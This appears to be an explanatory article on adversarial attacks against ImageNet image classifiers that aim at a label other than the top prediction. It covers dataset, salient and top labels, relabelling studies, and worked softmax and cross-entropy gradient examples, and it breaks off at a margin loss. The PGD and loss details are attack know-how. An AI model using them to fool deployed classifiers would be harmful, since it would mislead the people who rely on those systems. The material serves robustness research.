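# Adversarial attacks on a label that is not the classifier's top prediction

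## Three labels for one image, and what an attack on a label is

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against every label on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring label. An adversarial attack makes small changes to the picture to move the scores in a direction the attacker has chosen. Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, and they usually count an attack as successful if the answer changes. This test works poorly when the attacker cares about a label that was not the original answer. Such cases are common because the label in a dataset, the label a person would give and the label a classifier scores highest often differ.

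In ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which researchers most often test classifiers, pictures of a uniformed soldier in a spiked helmet have the label "pickelhaube", the German name for the helmet. When Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked people to name the main object in such pictures, they tended to choose "military uniform", which is also an ImageNet label. The classifiers in the study mostly output "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms often appear in ImageNet's pickelhaube pictures, while the helmet seldom appears in its uniform pictures.

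### ImageNet and the three labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. By August 2014 it held about 14 million images under 21,841 headings (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The part that matters for attacks is a much smaller subset made for an annual competition that began in 2010. The organisers picked 1,000 categories, from individual dog breeds to sunglasses, and collected photographs for them from Flickr and search engines. An accuracy figure "on ImageNet" nearly always refers to this subset, and usually to its 50,000 validation images, which developers keep out of training.

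Each of these photographs has exactly one label because, with 1,000 categories and more than a million images, naming every object in every picture would have been too expensive for the organisers. They knew this would affect the scoring, and gave the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that shows both a strawberry and an apple, where an algorithm cannot tell which fruit to name.

The single label that the benchmark records as correct is the *dataset label*. For the soldier it is "pickelhaube".

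The *salient label* is the one most people choose for the main object when they see the candidate labels side by side. Seeing the labels together matters because someone asked only "is there a pickelhaube in this picture?" will say yes even if they would have named another object first. Tsipras and colleagues showed each picture to nine annotators with a handful of candidate labels, asked for the main object, and took the majority's choice. The annotators were not experts, and the predictions of several classifiers helped determine the candidate labels. Unlike a dataset label, a salient label can be strong or weak, because some pictures have no obvious main object. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, consider dominance subjective and point out that many images show several objects of similar prominence.

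The *top label* is the label that a particular classifier scores highest on the unaltered image, so it depends on both the image and the classifier. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, show a photograph whose dataset label is "suspension bridge". The image-and-text model SigLIP 2 also gave "suspension bridge", but DINOv3 gave "viaduct" and EVA-02, the most accurate ImageNet classifier in their comparison, gave "pier".

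Three labels can agree or differ in exactly five ways:

| Pattern | Dataset label | Salient label | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | suspension bridge | suspension bridge | suspension bridge |
| Only the top label differs | french horn | french horn | cornet |
| Only the salient label differs | pickelhaube | military uniform | pickelhaube |
| Only the dataset label differs | passenger car | school bus | school bus |
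| All differ | sunglasses | bubble | snorkel |

The pictures are real, but some of the entries are guesses. The french horn that a classifier took for a cornet comes from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024). The school bus with the dataset label "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). The top label in that row is what a classifier would predict if it got the bus right. The last row is another picture from Kisel and colleagues, whose annotators found a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble in it, while DINOv3 predicted "snorkel". People voted on the main object only for the helmet picture, so "bubble" is only a plausible choice for the salient label.

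Each of these patterns is common enough to matter, since Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the validation set's dataset labels incorrect and found objects from more than one category in a third of the images.

### From pixels to a ranked list

For each label on its list, a classifier computes a raw score called a *logit*. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 of them per picture. To turn logits into probabilities, most single-label classifiers apply the *softmax* function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum. If $z_j$ is the logit of label $j$, its probability is

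$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with three labels, whose logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. It preserves their order, so the label with the largest logit is always the most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three would change nothing, and a gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat always makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat.

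Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, a label's probability can change while its logit stays the same. Suppose the chicken logit rises from 2.2 to 3.2 and the other logits don't change. The cat's probability drops from 0.21 to 0.10. If the chicken logit instead falls to 1.2, the cat's probability climbs to 0.37, and chicken is still in front at 0.45. Anyone claiming that an attack lowered a label's score therefore has to specify whether they mean the logit or the probability. Both can fall a long way without changing the classifier's answer.

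Sorting the labels by score gives each one a *rank*, with 1 the highest. Logits and softmax probabilities produce the same ranks. The *top-k* labels are the k labels with the highest scores, so top-1 is the top label. To handle cases like the strawberry and the apple in ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues let an algorithm submit five labels and marked it correct if any of them matched the dataset label. They also computed a stricter top-1 error, but it put the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 they used only the top-5 measure. Practice has since reversed, and Volkov and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy as the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition. The choice of k matters for an attack because a label that falls from rank 1 to rank 4 is no longer the top label but is still in the top 5.

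The *margin* of a label is its logit minus the highest logit among all the other labels. It is positive if the label is ranked first and negative if it is ranked lower. Unlike rank, the margin also shows how close a label is to becoming the top prediction, or to losing that position. For example, a label at rank 2 is much closer to the top with a margin of −0.1 than with a margin of −8.

Softmax assumes that every picture has exactly one right label. Peychev and colleagues reproduce a photograph with the dataset label "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, and for a picture like that the assumption is plainly false. A *multi-label classifier* drops it. Such a model applies a *sigmoid* function to each logit separately,

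$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and reports every label whose result exceeds a *threshold*, for example 0.5.

The sigmoid converts the textbook's three logits to 0.73 for cat, 0.90 for chicken and 0.57 for dog. These scores don't have to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model reports all three animals, and with a threshold of 0.6, it drops only the dog. Whether a label appears in the output depends on its own logit and the threshold, not its rank. To remove "cat", an attacker has to push its score below the threshold. A softmax classifier with the same logits would rank "chicken" first, so "cat" would not be in the output unless the system displays more than one label.

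### What an attack changes

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image's pixels, chosen to alter a classifier's output and usually too slight for a person to notice. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) counts a perturbation within a set size limit as adversarial if it changes the classifier's top label, regardless of how far any label's score moves.

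The size limit is called the *perturbation budget*. Without one, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker could substitute a different photograph. The most common kind of budget caps the change to every pixel value. Ozbulak and colleagues set the cap at 38/255 for one of their two attacks, so each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, could move by up to 38 steps. They chose a generous cap because they wanted many altered pictures that would also fool classifiers other than the one they had attacked. Other attacks limit or minimise the total change across the whole picture, and so allow large changes to a few pixels.

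Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a summary of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates *white-box* attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from *black-box* attackers, who have limited access to it. A white-box attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects each logit. A black-box attacker may see only the outputs, but can prepare the perturbation on a different classifier, since perturbations often transfer from one classifier to another.

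In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses the label that the classifier should output, such as "school bus" for the picture of the soldier. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, and Ozbulak and colleagues note that targeted attacks transfer to other classifiers far less often. "Wrong" normally means "different from the dataset label", so the usual definition of an untargeted attack already treats the dataset label, out of the three, as the correct one.

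To find a perturbation, a white-box attacker typically uses the *gradient*, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise or lower some chosen quantity. The standard method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It starts from the original picture and repeats one step:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_n - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_n, c)\right)\right)$$

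Here $J(x_n, c)$ is a loss that is small when the classifier gives label $c$ a high probability. Each step moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that reduces the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings any value outside the budget $\epsilon$ back within it. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps.

As written, the formula describes a targeted attack, because it makes label $c$ more probable. Replace the minus sign with a plus and the same procedure makes $c$ less probable. Nothing in the arithmetic requires $c$ to be the top label, or the dataset label. It can be any of the 1,000, and the one the attacker chooses to push down is the *attacked label*. (Whether its logit falls along with its probability depends on the loss.)

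The word "attack" covers two aims. A *prediction-changing attack* is meant to make some other label the top label, while a *score-lowering attack* is meant to reduce the score of a given label, whatever its initial rank.

If the attacked label starts at rank 1, the aims coincide. Pushing it out of first place and changing the classifier's answer are then the same event, the moment at which its margin turns negative. (A drop too small to reach that point is still progress for the score-lowering attacker and a failure for the prediction-changing one.)

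When the attacked label is not the top prediction, lowering its score and changing the prediction are separate goals. Suppose a classifier's top label for the soldier is "pickelhaube", with "military uniform" at rank 2, and an attacker wants to suppress "military uniform" because that is what people see. A score-lowering attack might push "military uniform" down to rank 400 and leave "pickelhaube" at the top. The attacker would have succeeded, but the altered picture would not be an adversarial example by the definition in Ozbulak and colleagues, because its top label is unchanged. A prediction-changing attack on the same picture could instead move "military uniform" into first place, which changes the prediction but promotes the label the attacker wanted to suppress.

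Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing which images to use. Ozbulak and colleagues tested seven classifiers and discarded every validation image that any of them got wrong, which left 19,025 of the 50,000. In those images, the dataset label was also the top label for all seven classifiers, so an attack on either label was an attack on both. The filter did not check whether that label was also the salient one. An image of a soldier with the dataset label "pickelhaube" would have passed if all seven classifiers also gave "pickelhaube" as the top label.

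## ImageNet relabelled: why people and classifiers name different things

The people who checked ImageNet's labels only had to say whether a given object was somewhere in a picture, not name what the picture showed. This is the main reason dataset labels and salient labels differ. Several groups have since asked people better questions about the images, most thoroughly in 2020 and 2026. Their results show fairly precisely how often people disagree with the dataset. How often people disagree with a classifier's top label matters more for an attack, but there is much less data on that.

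### How a search query became a label

ImageNet's makers started with nouns and then searched for pictures of them. For each category, they entered its WordNet synonyms into several search engines, both alone and with a word from the parent category added, as in "whippet" and "whippet dog". They repeated the searches in other languages. As Tsipras and colleagues point out, this step already fixed the label. A picture found by searching for "pickelhaube" could only enter the dataset under that label.

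Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the results. Each worker saw a description of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and ticked every picture that contained an object from that category. The instructions were to ignore clutter and anything that partly hid the object. Pictures ticked by a convincing majority of workers went into the dataset. Tsipras and colleagues call this the *CONTAINS* task.

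The workers did not know what the other categories were. Someone who sees a grid for one of ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds without knowing about the other 23 will tend to accept any similar terrier. The check therefore caught few of the search engines' mistakes between similar categories, and it could not catch a picture whose most prominent object was something else.

The competition's organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, tried to keep the 1,000 categories apart by choosing them so that none was an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy. But the hierarchy misses many overlaps. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists 151 categories in 48 problematic groups. For example, "bathtub" and "tub" are separate categories, although every bathtub is a tub.

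### What people choose when they see the alternatives

Tsipras and colleagues measured how much the form of the question matters. They drew ten validation images at random from each category, 10,000 in all. For each image, they pooled the top-5 predictions of ten classifiers and added the dataset label, which gave about 14 candidate labels. They then reran the CONTAINS task for every candidate, with nine annotators each. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators confirmed some other label at least as often as the dataset label. Even for images in which they saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten labels.

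In the study's *CLASSIFY* task, new annotators then chose among the most plausible labels. The study's salient labels come from these choices. The annotators also marked one label for each distinct object. They accepted far fewer labels when they could see the alternatives. Only 6,761 images went through this stage. For most of the others, annotators had already selected the dataset label far more often than any other. The remaining 150 were probably mislabelled, since no annotator had found the labelled object in them.

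The annotators found several objects in 2,156 images. In 650 of these (30%), most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the dataset label. Over the whole sample, the main label people chose matched the dataset label on only about 80% of images, even though the dataset label was always among the options.

Disputes about the main object account for only 650 of the roughly 2,000 mismatched images (20% of the dataset), or about a third. Most of the others show a single object that people called by a different name. Volkov and colleagues, who compared their own labels with this dataset, count 1,327 such images in it, about twice as many as those with a disputed main object.

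The classifiers' top-1 accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on images with several objects than on the full set. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the picture, so the classifiers were usually naming something that was there.

On the 650 images, the classifiers in the study matched the dataset label much more often than would be expected from picking an object at random. A classifier that picked the most prominent object would mostly have missed the label. The classifiers had learned which object would be the ImageNet label, even though people looking at the same picture would have chosen another.

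For example, if a search for "military uniform" had found the photograph of the soldier in the spiked helmet, a worker would have ticked it just as correctly, and its label would be "military uniform". ImageNet's makers collected the training images in the same way, so the one-sided overlap between helmets and uniforms comes from what each search returned.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training pictures labelled "pickelhaube" also show a uniform, and that 20 of 1,000 labelled "military uniform" also show the helmet. Among training pictures that contain both, "pickelhaube" is then the correct label 45 times as often as "military uniform". A classifier that has learned these proportions, and considers only these two labels, gives "pickelhaube" a probability of 0.98 and "military uniform" 0.02. The logits differ by the natural logarithm of 45, or about 3.8. The label that people prefer, "military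 uniform", comes second, although the classifier's ranking is correct by the standards of its training.

### Relabelling the whole validation set

In the same year, Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the full validation set, which they called Reassessed Labels, or *ReaL*. They used six classifiers to generate about seven candidate labels per image. Five raters saw up to eight candidates at once, answered yes, no or maybe for each, and were told to answer yes or no only if they were 95% sure. The researchers then combined the answers using a statistical model of each rater's reliability, which gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. *ReaL accuracy* counts a classifier's top label as correct if it matches any of the image's new labels.

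The original dataset labels were right 90.0% of the time when scored in this way, as if they were a classifier's predictions. Two 2020 classifiers, BiT-L and Noisy Student, scored 90.5%, so their top predictions matched what people would accept slightly more often than the dataset labels did. However, the raters judged which objects were present without choosing a main one, so a ReaL label does not necessarily name the most salient object.

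The largest effort so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026. The researchers trained seven annotators, who drew a box around every object from an ImageNet category that stood out on first viewing. The annotators saw suggestions from classifiers and detectors, which they could ignore. The researchers had set out to label everything visible, but gave that up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked.

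They found objects from several categories in 33.3% of the images and no ImageNet object in 3.8%. They judged 12% of the dataset labels wrong. By the published counts, these are the labels of the 1,886 images with no ImageNet object and of another 4,150 that contain one or more, but not the one in the label.

The new labels changed some models' scores much more than others. The table gives results for four models, in per cent. The two right-hand columns come from a separate test in which the researchers cut each object out of its picture and classified the crops one by one.

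| Model | Matches the dataset label | Matches any ReImageNet label | Names the largest object from its crop | Names at least one object from its crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (multimodal) | 69.5 | 74.9 | 69.8 | 81.7 |
| SigLIP 2 giant (image and text) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 82.2 | 93.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 (supervised) | 87.1 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 90.9 |
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.3 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 92.2 |

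Multimodal models, which answer in free text, gained five to six points of accuracy from the new labels. Supervised classifiers, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2, probably because they had already learned the dataset's labelling quirks and were scored as correct for reproducing them. Among pictures that show one kind of object and have a wrong dataset label, GPT-5.4 named the object correctly in 46% and EVA-02 in 36%, although EVA-02 was far more accurate overall.

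In the crop test, the last two columns differ by 11 or 12 points for every model in the table, so in roughly a tenth of images a model fails on the largest object but recognises a smaller one. The test is weaker evidence about which label a model would rank first for the whole image, because the models classified each object separately.

The annotators marked some objects as *dominant*, meaning that a person notices them immediately. These are not always the largest objects. The annotators marked a hockey puck that takes up little of its picture, but not a doormat that fills most of the frame. An image can have several dominant objects or none.

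ReImageNet found several labels in 33.3% of images, well above the 11.0%, 14.9%, 18.3% and 21.6% found in four earlier audits. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to starting with exhaustive labelling. But the way the earlier researchers selected images also lowered their rates.

In ReaL, 7,443 of 50,000 images (14.9%) have more than one label, but raters saw only 24,889 of the 50,000. Beyer and colleagues kept the dataset label without asking raters whenever all the proposing classifiers agreed with it, so a picture of a dog on a couch would count as having one label if every classifier named the breed. Among the images raters saw, about 29% had more than one label. Tsipras and colleagues found more than one label in 2,156 of 10,000 images (21.6%), and the rate was 32% among the 6,761 that reached their second stage. Both groups selected images where a second label was more likely,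 so the rates among inspected images are probably too high for the whole validation set, while the headline rates are too low.

The lowest figure, 11.0%, comes from Northcutt and colleagues' audit of label errors, which covered 5,440 images. These images are unlikely to be typical, since EVA-02 matches the dataset label on only 63% of them. The 18.3% is from Shankar and colleagues. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of 30.0% for a sample of 1,000 images that Shankar's group labelled by hand.

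ReImageNet's labelling rules slightly raise its rate of multi-label images by giving some single objects two correct labels. A picture of an agaric automatically gets the label "mushroom" as well, and a woollen cardigan is labelled both "cardigan" and "wool".

None of these relabellings is final. Kisel and colleagues compared the audits available in 2024 and found that only 33% of validation images had the same labels in every audit that had examined them. In their 2026 paper on multimodal models, annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o's answer differed from the annotators' own careful new labels. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

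*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) finds that ReaL and ReImageNet agree for 86% of images on whether the dataset label is right. It counts 15.7% of labels as wrong under ReaL and 11.1% under ReImageNet, where the count leaves out images the annotators were unsure about. Somewhere between a tenth and a sixth of dataset labels therefore seem to name something that isn't in the picture.

### Why the labels come apart

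The most common reason people and classifiers name different things is that a picture shows several objects. Kisel and colleagues (2024) show a photograph labelled "computer mouse" in the dataset that also contains objects from at least 11 other categories, including a printer, a desk and an iPod. A rule to label the main object would not settle which label is right for that picture. Peychev and colleagues found that, across the classifiers they tested, up to 60% of apparent errors named something else in the image.

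A photograph of a single object can fit two labels when one names a part of the other. Nearly every computer keyboard has a space bar, and ImageNet has a category for each. It also has categories for "car wheel" and "sports car". A person shown both labels for a photograph of a car will usually choose "sports car", but the dataset label depends on which search found the photograph. An attacker can't easily treat the two as separate targets, because the wheel's pixels also belong to the car.

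Some ImageNet categories are *near-synonyms*, such as "laptop" and "notebook". Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, labelled 36% of the training images in the "laptop" category as "laptop" and 45% as "notebook". "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are also separate categories. In WordNet, a sunglass is a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but ImageNet's image searches returned the kind that people wear. The choice between such names is close to arbitrary for both people and classifiers, so an attack that lowers the score for "laptop" and leaves "notebook" as the top prediction changes the answer but not its meaning.

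The salient label is itself unreliable for *breeds and species that lay people can't tell apart*. Kisel and colleagues (2024) had an expert check the validation images of four members of the weasel family. The dataset label was right for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels and 32% of the polecats. Of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", one showed a black-footed ferret, and 80% showed domestic ferrets, for which ImageNet has no category. In Tsipras and colleagues' comparison, people mixed up categories within a group, such as dog breeds, more than classifiers did. So when the majority's choice differs from the classifier's top label on a picture of a terrier, the classifier may well be right.

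The helmet was an example of *learned co-occurrence*, which Beyer and colleagues measured in other categories. More than three quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that chose at random among the correct labels would match the dataset label on 29.9% of these pictures, and Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%. Nothing in the pictures makes "desktop computer" a better answer than "monitor", but Noisy Student had learned which of the correct labels the dataset uses.

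The object that people name may also be cropped out before the image reaches the classifier. The usual preparation for ImageNet resizes a photograph and keeps only the central square, so an object near the edge can be partly or completely lost. Guo took correctly labelled images that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong with this central crop, and tried 324 other crops of each. For 90% of the images, at least one crop produced the dataset label. That figure overstates the effect of framing, because with 324 attempts a crop can easily produce the label by chance. When Guo did the same with wrongly labelled images, at least one crop produced that wrong label for 78% of them.

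Other disagreements come from *plain label errors*. ReImageNet's annotators found a picture labelled "pier" in the dataset that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Many pictures in the "tiger cat" category show actual tigers, which have a separate category. All the validation pictures labelled "canoe" show kayaks, for which ImageNet has no category. In cases like the bridge and the tigers, a good classifier's top label should match the one people would give and differ from the dataset's.

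The remaining cases are *plain model errors*, where the top label names nothing in the picture. Kisel and colleagues' 2026 paper shows a photograph of a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble, along with predictions from seven models. Six were wrong, with three predicting "snorkel" and three "scuba diver", presumably because a bubble in front of a face with glasses suggests someone under water.

Classifiers name something absent from the image less often than accuracy figures suggest, even on the images that look hardest. Guo collected the 1,892 validation images that all 66 supervised classifiers in his main analysis got wrong. Among those with a clear ReImageNet annotation, 61% had a wrong dataset label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier named correctly. For 71% of the images, at least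 one of the 66 classifiers named something that was there. If an attack study counts any answer other than the dataset label as a success, all 1,892 images count as successes before they are modified.

### Where the salient label ranks

Most of these figures compare people with the dataset, and comparing people with the classifier's top label can give very different results. For example, when an image of a tiger is labelled "tiger cat", people may disagree with the dataset but agree with the classifier.

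The broadest evidence is again from Tsipras and colleagues, who checked how often each classifier's top label matched the main object that people had chosen. The best classifiers of 2020 matched on roughly 80% of images, nearly the same rate as the dataset labels. Some of the remaining images show dog breeds and the like, where people's choice deserves little weight.

Volkov and colleagues ran a more recent check on a much smaller set of images, the 668 multi-label images in ReImageNet with at least one dominant object. Depending on the model, the top label matched a dominant object in 71% to 79% of them. In 323 of these images, all the dominant objects had the same label, which is the closest case to having a single salient label. On those images, the top label matched 63% of the time for EfficientNetV2, 74% for EVA-02 and 82% for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 did best here despite having the lowest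 ordinary accuracy of the three, which fits the idea that training on ImageNet's labels teaches a classifier to name things that people would not.

These percentages are rough. With 323 images, sampling error alone is about five points either way. The annotators introduced the dominant mark partway through the project, to save work on images with many objects, so few images have it, and those probably contain more objects than most. The mark also records the judgement of trained annotators, not a majority vote. Even so, the results suggest that when a picture has several objects and one stands out, a classifier chooses a different label about a quarter of the time.

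None of these studies gives the full distribution of the salient label's rank, so it is harder to tell how far down the label is when it isn't first. The closest substitute is the dataset label, for which Tsipras and colleagues list top-1 and top-5 accuracy. ResNet-50 ranks the dataset label first on 76.1% of images and in the top five on 92.9%, so when the label isn't first, it is between second and fifth about 70% of the time. For EfficientNet-B7, the most accurate classifier on their list, the same calculation gives about 80%. If salient labels behave similarly, most of those that aren't ranked first are still in the top five.

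There are two reasons to doubt that they behave similarly. Classifiers train on dataset labels, which should keep those labels near the top even when another label ranks first. And a label just below the top is often only a wrong guess about the same object. Among images where the dataset label ranked between second and fifth, Tsipras and colleagues found that the dataset label and the top label belonged to two different objects in the picture only about 20% of the time for recent classifiers. Peychev and colleagues report a figure of up to 60%, but it covers all errors and uses different annotations, so the two results need not conflict.

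Other results also suggest that a classifier's secondary labels carry real information. Beyer and colleagues found that classifiers' second and third predictions were correct much less often than the first, but far more often than chance. Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 classifiers more strictly. For a picture with three valid labels, for example, they counted how many of those labels were in the classifier's top three. To stop classifiers from guessing one object from another, they also made pictures by pasting two to nine cropped objects onto a black background. Classifiers trained with one label per image still ranked several correct labels near the top.

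The classifiers varied a great deal in how well they did this, and their ordinary accuracy did not predict it well. A classifier called VOLO-D5, 56th by top-1 accuracy, came third on the pasted pictures. So two classifiers with the same top label can rank the salient label quite differently, and an attack on that label would start from a different rank in each. But the scores can't be converted into ranks. The formula that Anzaku and colleagues print credits a classifier for each of the 1,000 labels it correctly leaves out, which would put every classifier above 98%. Their best reported score is 74.5%, so they must have calculated it more strictly.

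The second-ranked label can also score almost as high as the top one. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of an image that a classifier relies on, includes a validation photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle. The classifier, a small vision transformer, gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. Their logits differ by less than 0.07, compared with 3.8 in the invented example of the soldier.

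## A worked example: lowering the score of the second-ranked label

Suppose a classifier gives the photograph of the soldier a logit of 5.0 for "pickelhaube", 4.0 for "military uniform" and 2.5 for "rifle", and the other 997 labels together add 10 to the softmax denominator. The numbers and the rifle are invented for this example. If the 997 labels contribute equally, each has a logit of about −4.6.

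The exponentials of the three logits are 148.4, 54.6 and 12.2, and those of all other labels total 10.0, so the sum is 225.2. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 65.9% for "pickelhaube", 24.2% for "military uniform", 5.4% for "rifle" and 4.4% for everything else. The attacked label is "military uniform". Most people would choose it for the picture, but this classifier ranks it second.

### Three changes to the logits

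For simplicity, this example assumes that the attacker can set the logits directly, although a real attacker can only change pixels. The table compares three changes, each of which moves one logit by 2.

| | Unaltered image | Pickelhaube raised by 2 | Uniform lowered by 2 | Pickelhaube lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform's logit | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Uniform's probability | 24.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
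| Uniform's rank | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Top label | pickelhaube, 65.9% | pickelhaube, 93.5% | pickelhaube, 83.4% | military uniform, 56.4% |

Raising the logit of "pickelhaube" cuts the probability of "military uniform" to about a fifth of what it was, without changing the logit or rank of "military uniform". The probability falls because the softmax denominator grows from 225 to 1,173.

Lowering the logit of "military uniform" itself produces almost the same probability. The two attacks look equally effective from the probabilities alone, which are 4.7% and 4.2%, but they differ if the operator of the system then deletes "pickelhaube" from the list of labels. In the image where the attacker had raised "pickelhaube", "military uniform" jumps to 71% and becomes the top prediction, because the stronger competitor is gone. In the image where the attacker had lowered "military uniform", it reaches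 only 25% and stays behind "rifle", at 41%, because the attack weakened the label itself.

Lowering "pickelhaube" is a successful prediction-changing attack, but it more than doubles the probability of "military uniform" and makes it the classifier's answer.

### What cross-entropy does to the other labels

Most attacks don't set out to raise "pickelhaube", but the standard loss does it anyway. The *cross-entropy* loss for a label $s$ is the negative logarithm of its probability:

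$$L_s = -\log p_s = -z_s + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

An attack that wants to make $s$ less probable increases this loss. To see which logits it moves, differentiate with respect to each one. The first term contributes −1 for $z_s$ and nothing for the other labels. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_j$ is $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. So

$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial z_s} = p_s - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq s)$$

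For "military uniform" this comes to −0.76 for its own logit, +0.66 for "pickelhaube", +0.05 for "rifle" and +0.04 for the rest combined. The entries always sum to zero, so the loss pushes the other labels up by the same total as it pushes the attacked label down, in proportion to the probabilities they already have. Here 87% of the upward push goes to "pickelhaube".

That share grows as the attack proceeds, because the top label receives a larger part of each push as its probability rises. Once the logit of "pickelhaube" has risen by 2, its share is 98%.

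None of this is a problem when the attacked label is ranked first. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) give an example with three labels, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Attacking the top label gives gradients of −0.36, +0.29 and +0.07, so most of the upward push goes to the second label, which has the best chance of overtaking it. This is what an attacker wants when trying to change the prediction. If the attacker instead targets the second label, the formula gives +0.64, −0.71 and +0.07, and nine tenths of the upward push goes to the label that is already ranked first.

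Cross-entropy has a different weakness when the attacked label is first with a probability near 1. All the entries are then close to zero, $p_s - 1$ because $p_s$ is nearly 1 and the others because their probabilities are tiny. The sign function in projected gradient descent ignores the size of the gradient, so a small gradient is harmless until the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show this in a published defence for small images. The gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and the attack made no progress. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's predicted labels, made the attack work much better. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes gradients shrinking in a similar way in targeted attacks, once the target label is far enough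 ahead of the others.

The gradient does not vanish for a label at rank 2, because the label's probability can't exceed one half and the gradient for its own logit is therefore at least 0.5 in size. As the top label approaches certainty, the gradient tends to −1 for the attacked label's logit and +1 for the top label's. In that limit, raising the top label's logit by a small amount increases the loss as much as lowering the attacked label's logit by the same amount.

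Minimising the probability $p_s$ directly doesn't help. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $-p_s$, so a gradient step to lower $p_s$ has the same direction as one to raise $L_s$.

### The same effect in pixels

The logits of a real classifier don't move independently. A pixel affects many of them at once, and the gradient for a pixel value $x$ adds up the effects:

$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial x} = (p_s - 1)\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x} + \sum_{j \neq s} p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}$$

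Suppose that brightening one pixel on the helmet by a small step raises the logit of "pickelhaube" by 0.10. Soldiers in such helmets usually wear uniforms, so the same step also raises the logit of "military uniform" by 0.05. The pixel's gradient is then −0.76 × 0.05 + 0.66 × 0.10, or about +0.03. Because the gradient is positive, the attack brightens the pixel, which raises the logit of "military uniform", the label the attack is supposed to suppress.

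If their effects add, ten such pixels bring the logit of "pickelhaube" to 6.0 and that of "military uniform" to 4.5. The probability of "military uniform" falls from 24.2% to 17.5%, so the loss improves even though the attack has raised the logit it was meant to lower.

If a pixel raises "military uniform" less than 87% as much as it raises "pickelhaube" (the same 87% as before), the attack moves it in the direction that raises both labels. Above 87%, the attack moves the pixel the other way, which lowers both. This ignores the other labels, which have little weight here. So cross-entropy does not strengthen the top label on every image, and how often it does depends on how much the two labels depend on the same features.

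### Why a margin loss returns the unaltered image

The best-known alternative to cross-entropy comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They compared seven objectives for finding the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier output a chosen label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, did poorly, and they settled on one built from the gap between two logits. For an untargeted attack on label $s$, the corresponding loss is

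$$f(x') = \max\left(z_s - \max_{j \neq s} z_j,\; -\kappa\right)$$

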